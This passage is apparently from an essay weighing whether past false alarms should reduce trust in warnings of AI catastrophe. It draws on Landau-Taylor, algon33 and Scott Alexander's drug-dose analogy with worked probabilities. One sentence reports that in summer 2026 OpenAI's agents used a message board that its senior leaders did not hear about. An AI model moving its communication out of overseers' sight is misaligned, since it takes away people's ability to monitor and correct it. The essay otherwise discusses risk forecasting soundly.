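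Landau-Taylor's argument is about how often alarms prove correct. If he is right, an AI catastrophe is less likely than the warnings suggest. But if one happened, some people would still have predicted it, and others would have found the prediction easier to dismiss because so many earlier alarms had been false.

A cruder version of the argument cites a single misplaced fear. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, has compared worries about AI to old worries about coffee, according to algon33's *The doomers were right*. One example can't show much, because it's just as easy to name a danger that people took too lightly, such as tobacco or lead in petrol. To use the past as a guide, sceptics would have to show that people overestimate dangers more often than they underestimate them, and nobody seems to have counted how often each happens.

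algon33 adds that many of the mocked predictions came true in part. Coffee houses did help revolutionaries organise, and machines did put textile workers out of work. The benefits were larger and the damage smaller than people had feared. This doesn't help AI's critics very much, since those were vague predictions of social change, and algon33 chose them for having come true. It does show how a warning can be right about the direction of a change and wrong about its size.

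Some of the most cited AI researchers are among those warning of a catastrophe. This differs from 2008, when a few people feared that a new particle accelerator near Geneva would create a black hole and destroy the Earth, but the physicists who understood it best agreed that it was safe. The AI researchers could be wrong, but outsiders can't dismiss their fear as a misunderstanding of the technology.

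### When does a warning become a false alarm?

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* that people treat cautious advice as a failed prediction. He imagines a doctor who tells a patient not to take 100 milligrams of an untested drug, because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens with 250 and then 500 milligrams. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies.

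How much trust someone should lose after an uneventful period depends on how likely they said disaster was. Suppose one theory implies a 2% chance of disaster at each step, another implies no chance, and both seem equally likely at first. After three safe steps, the probability of the first theory falls only from 50% to 48.5%. It would take about 34 safe steps to halve the odds on it. A theory that implied a 90% chance at each step would be almost ruled out after three safe steps, because under that theory they had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening.

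Alexander limits the argument to risks that grow over time and are bound to materialise eventually, just as any drug becomes toxic at a large enough dose. He wouldn't apply it to someone who predicts at every election that the winner will become a dictator, since that doesn't become more likely each time. He includes AI because it will have to become powerful at some point. But a powerful technology isn't necessarily catastrophic. If developers learn to control AI as fast as they make it more capable, there may be no level of capability at which it causes a catastrophe. The drug comparison therefore assumes part of what the sceptics dispute.

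Landau-Taylor complains that careful forecasters speak only of possibilities, so nobody can prove them wrong. Alexander would call the same habit honest. Forecasters can best satisfy both by stating probabilities and making many smaller predictions that could prove wrong within a year or two.

### Warnings from the people building it

Unlike most of the people in charge before earlier disasters, AI developers give many of the warnings themselves. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, whereas NASA's managers didn't tell the public that the shuttle might explode. It would be hard for these AI leaders to claim after a catastrophe that nobody had told them AI was dangerous.

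That makes it very unlikely that a general warning would go unread, but it doesn't guarantee that specific warnings will reach decision-makers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's senior leaders did not hear about the message board its agents were using, although staff had found it. A company may also believe a warning and carry on because it expects a less careful competitor to take its place if it stops. And developers stand to gain from describing their product as immensely powerful, which gives outsiders a reason to discount what they say.

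Warnings can add to the danger. Landau-Taylor writes that Yudkowsky's predictions helped inspire Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and others to found the companies now building advanced AI. If one of those companies caused a catastrophe, its founders would have made things worse by acting on the warning rather than ignoring it.

The number of warnings about AI also makes the record harder to interpret. Writers have described so many routes to disaster that one will probably match whatever happens, just as some of 200 forecasters will be right by luck. But a developer who read all the warnings beforehand could not tell which one to act on, and could not guard against every route.

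A stricter count would include only mechanisms that people with evidence had ranked among the few most likely. The chance that someone will have warned of the mechanism behind an AI catastrophe might then fall from 60–85% to 40–65%. Researchers could make this estimate less of a guess by publishing, in advance, short ranked lists of the mechanisms they consider most likely, with dates and reasons.
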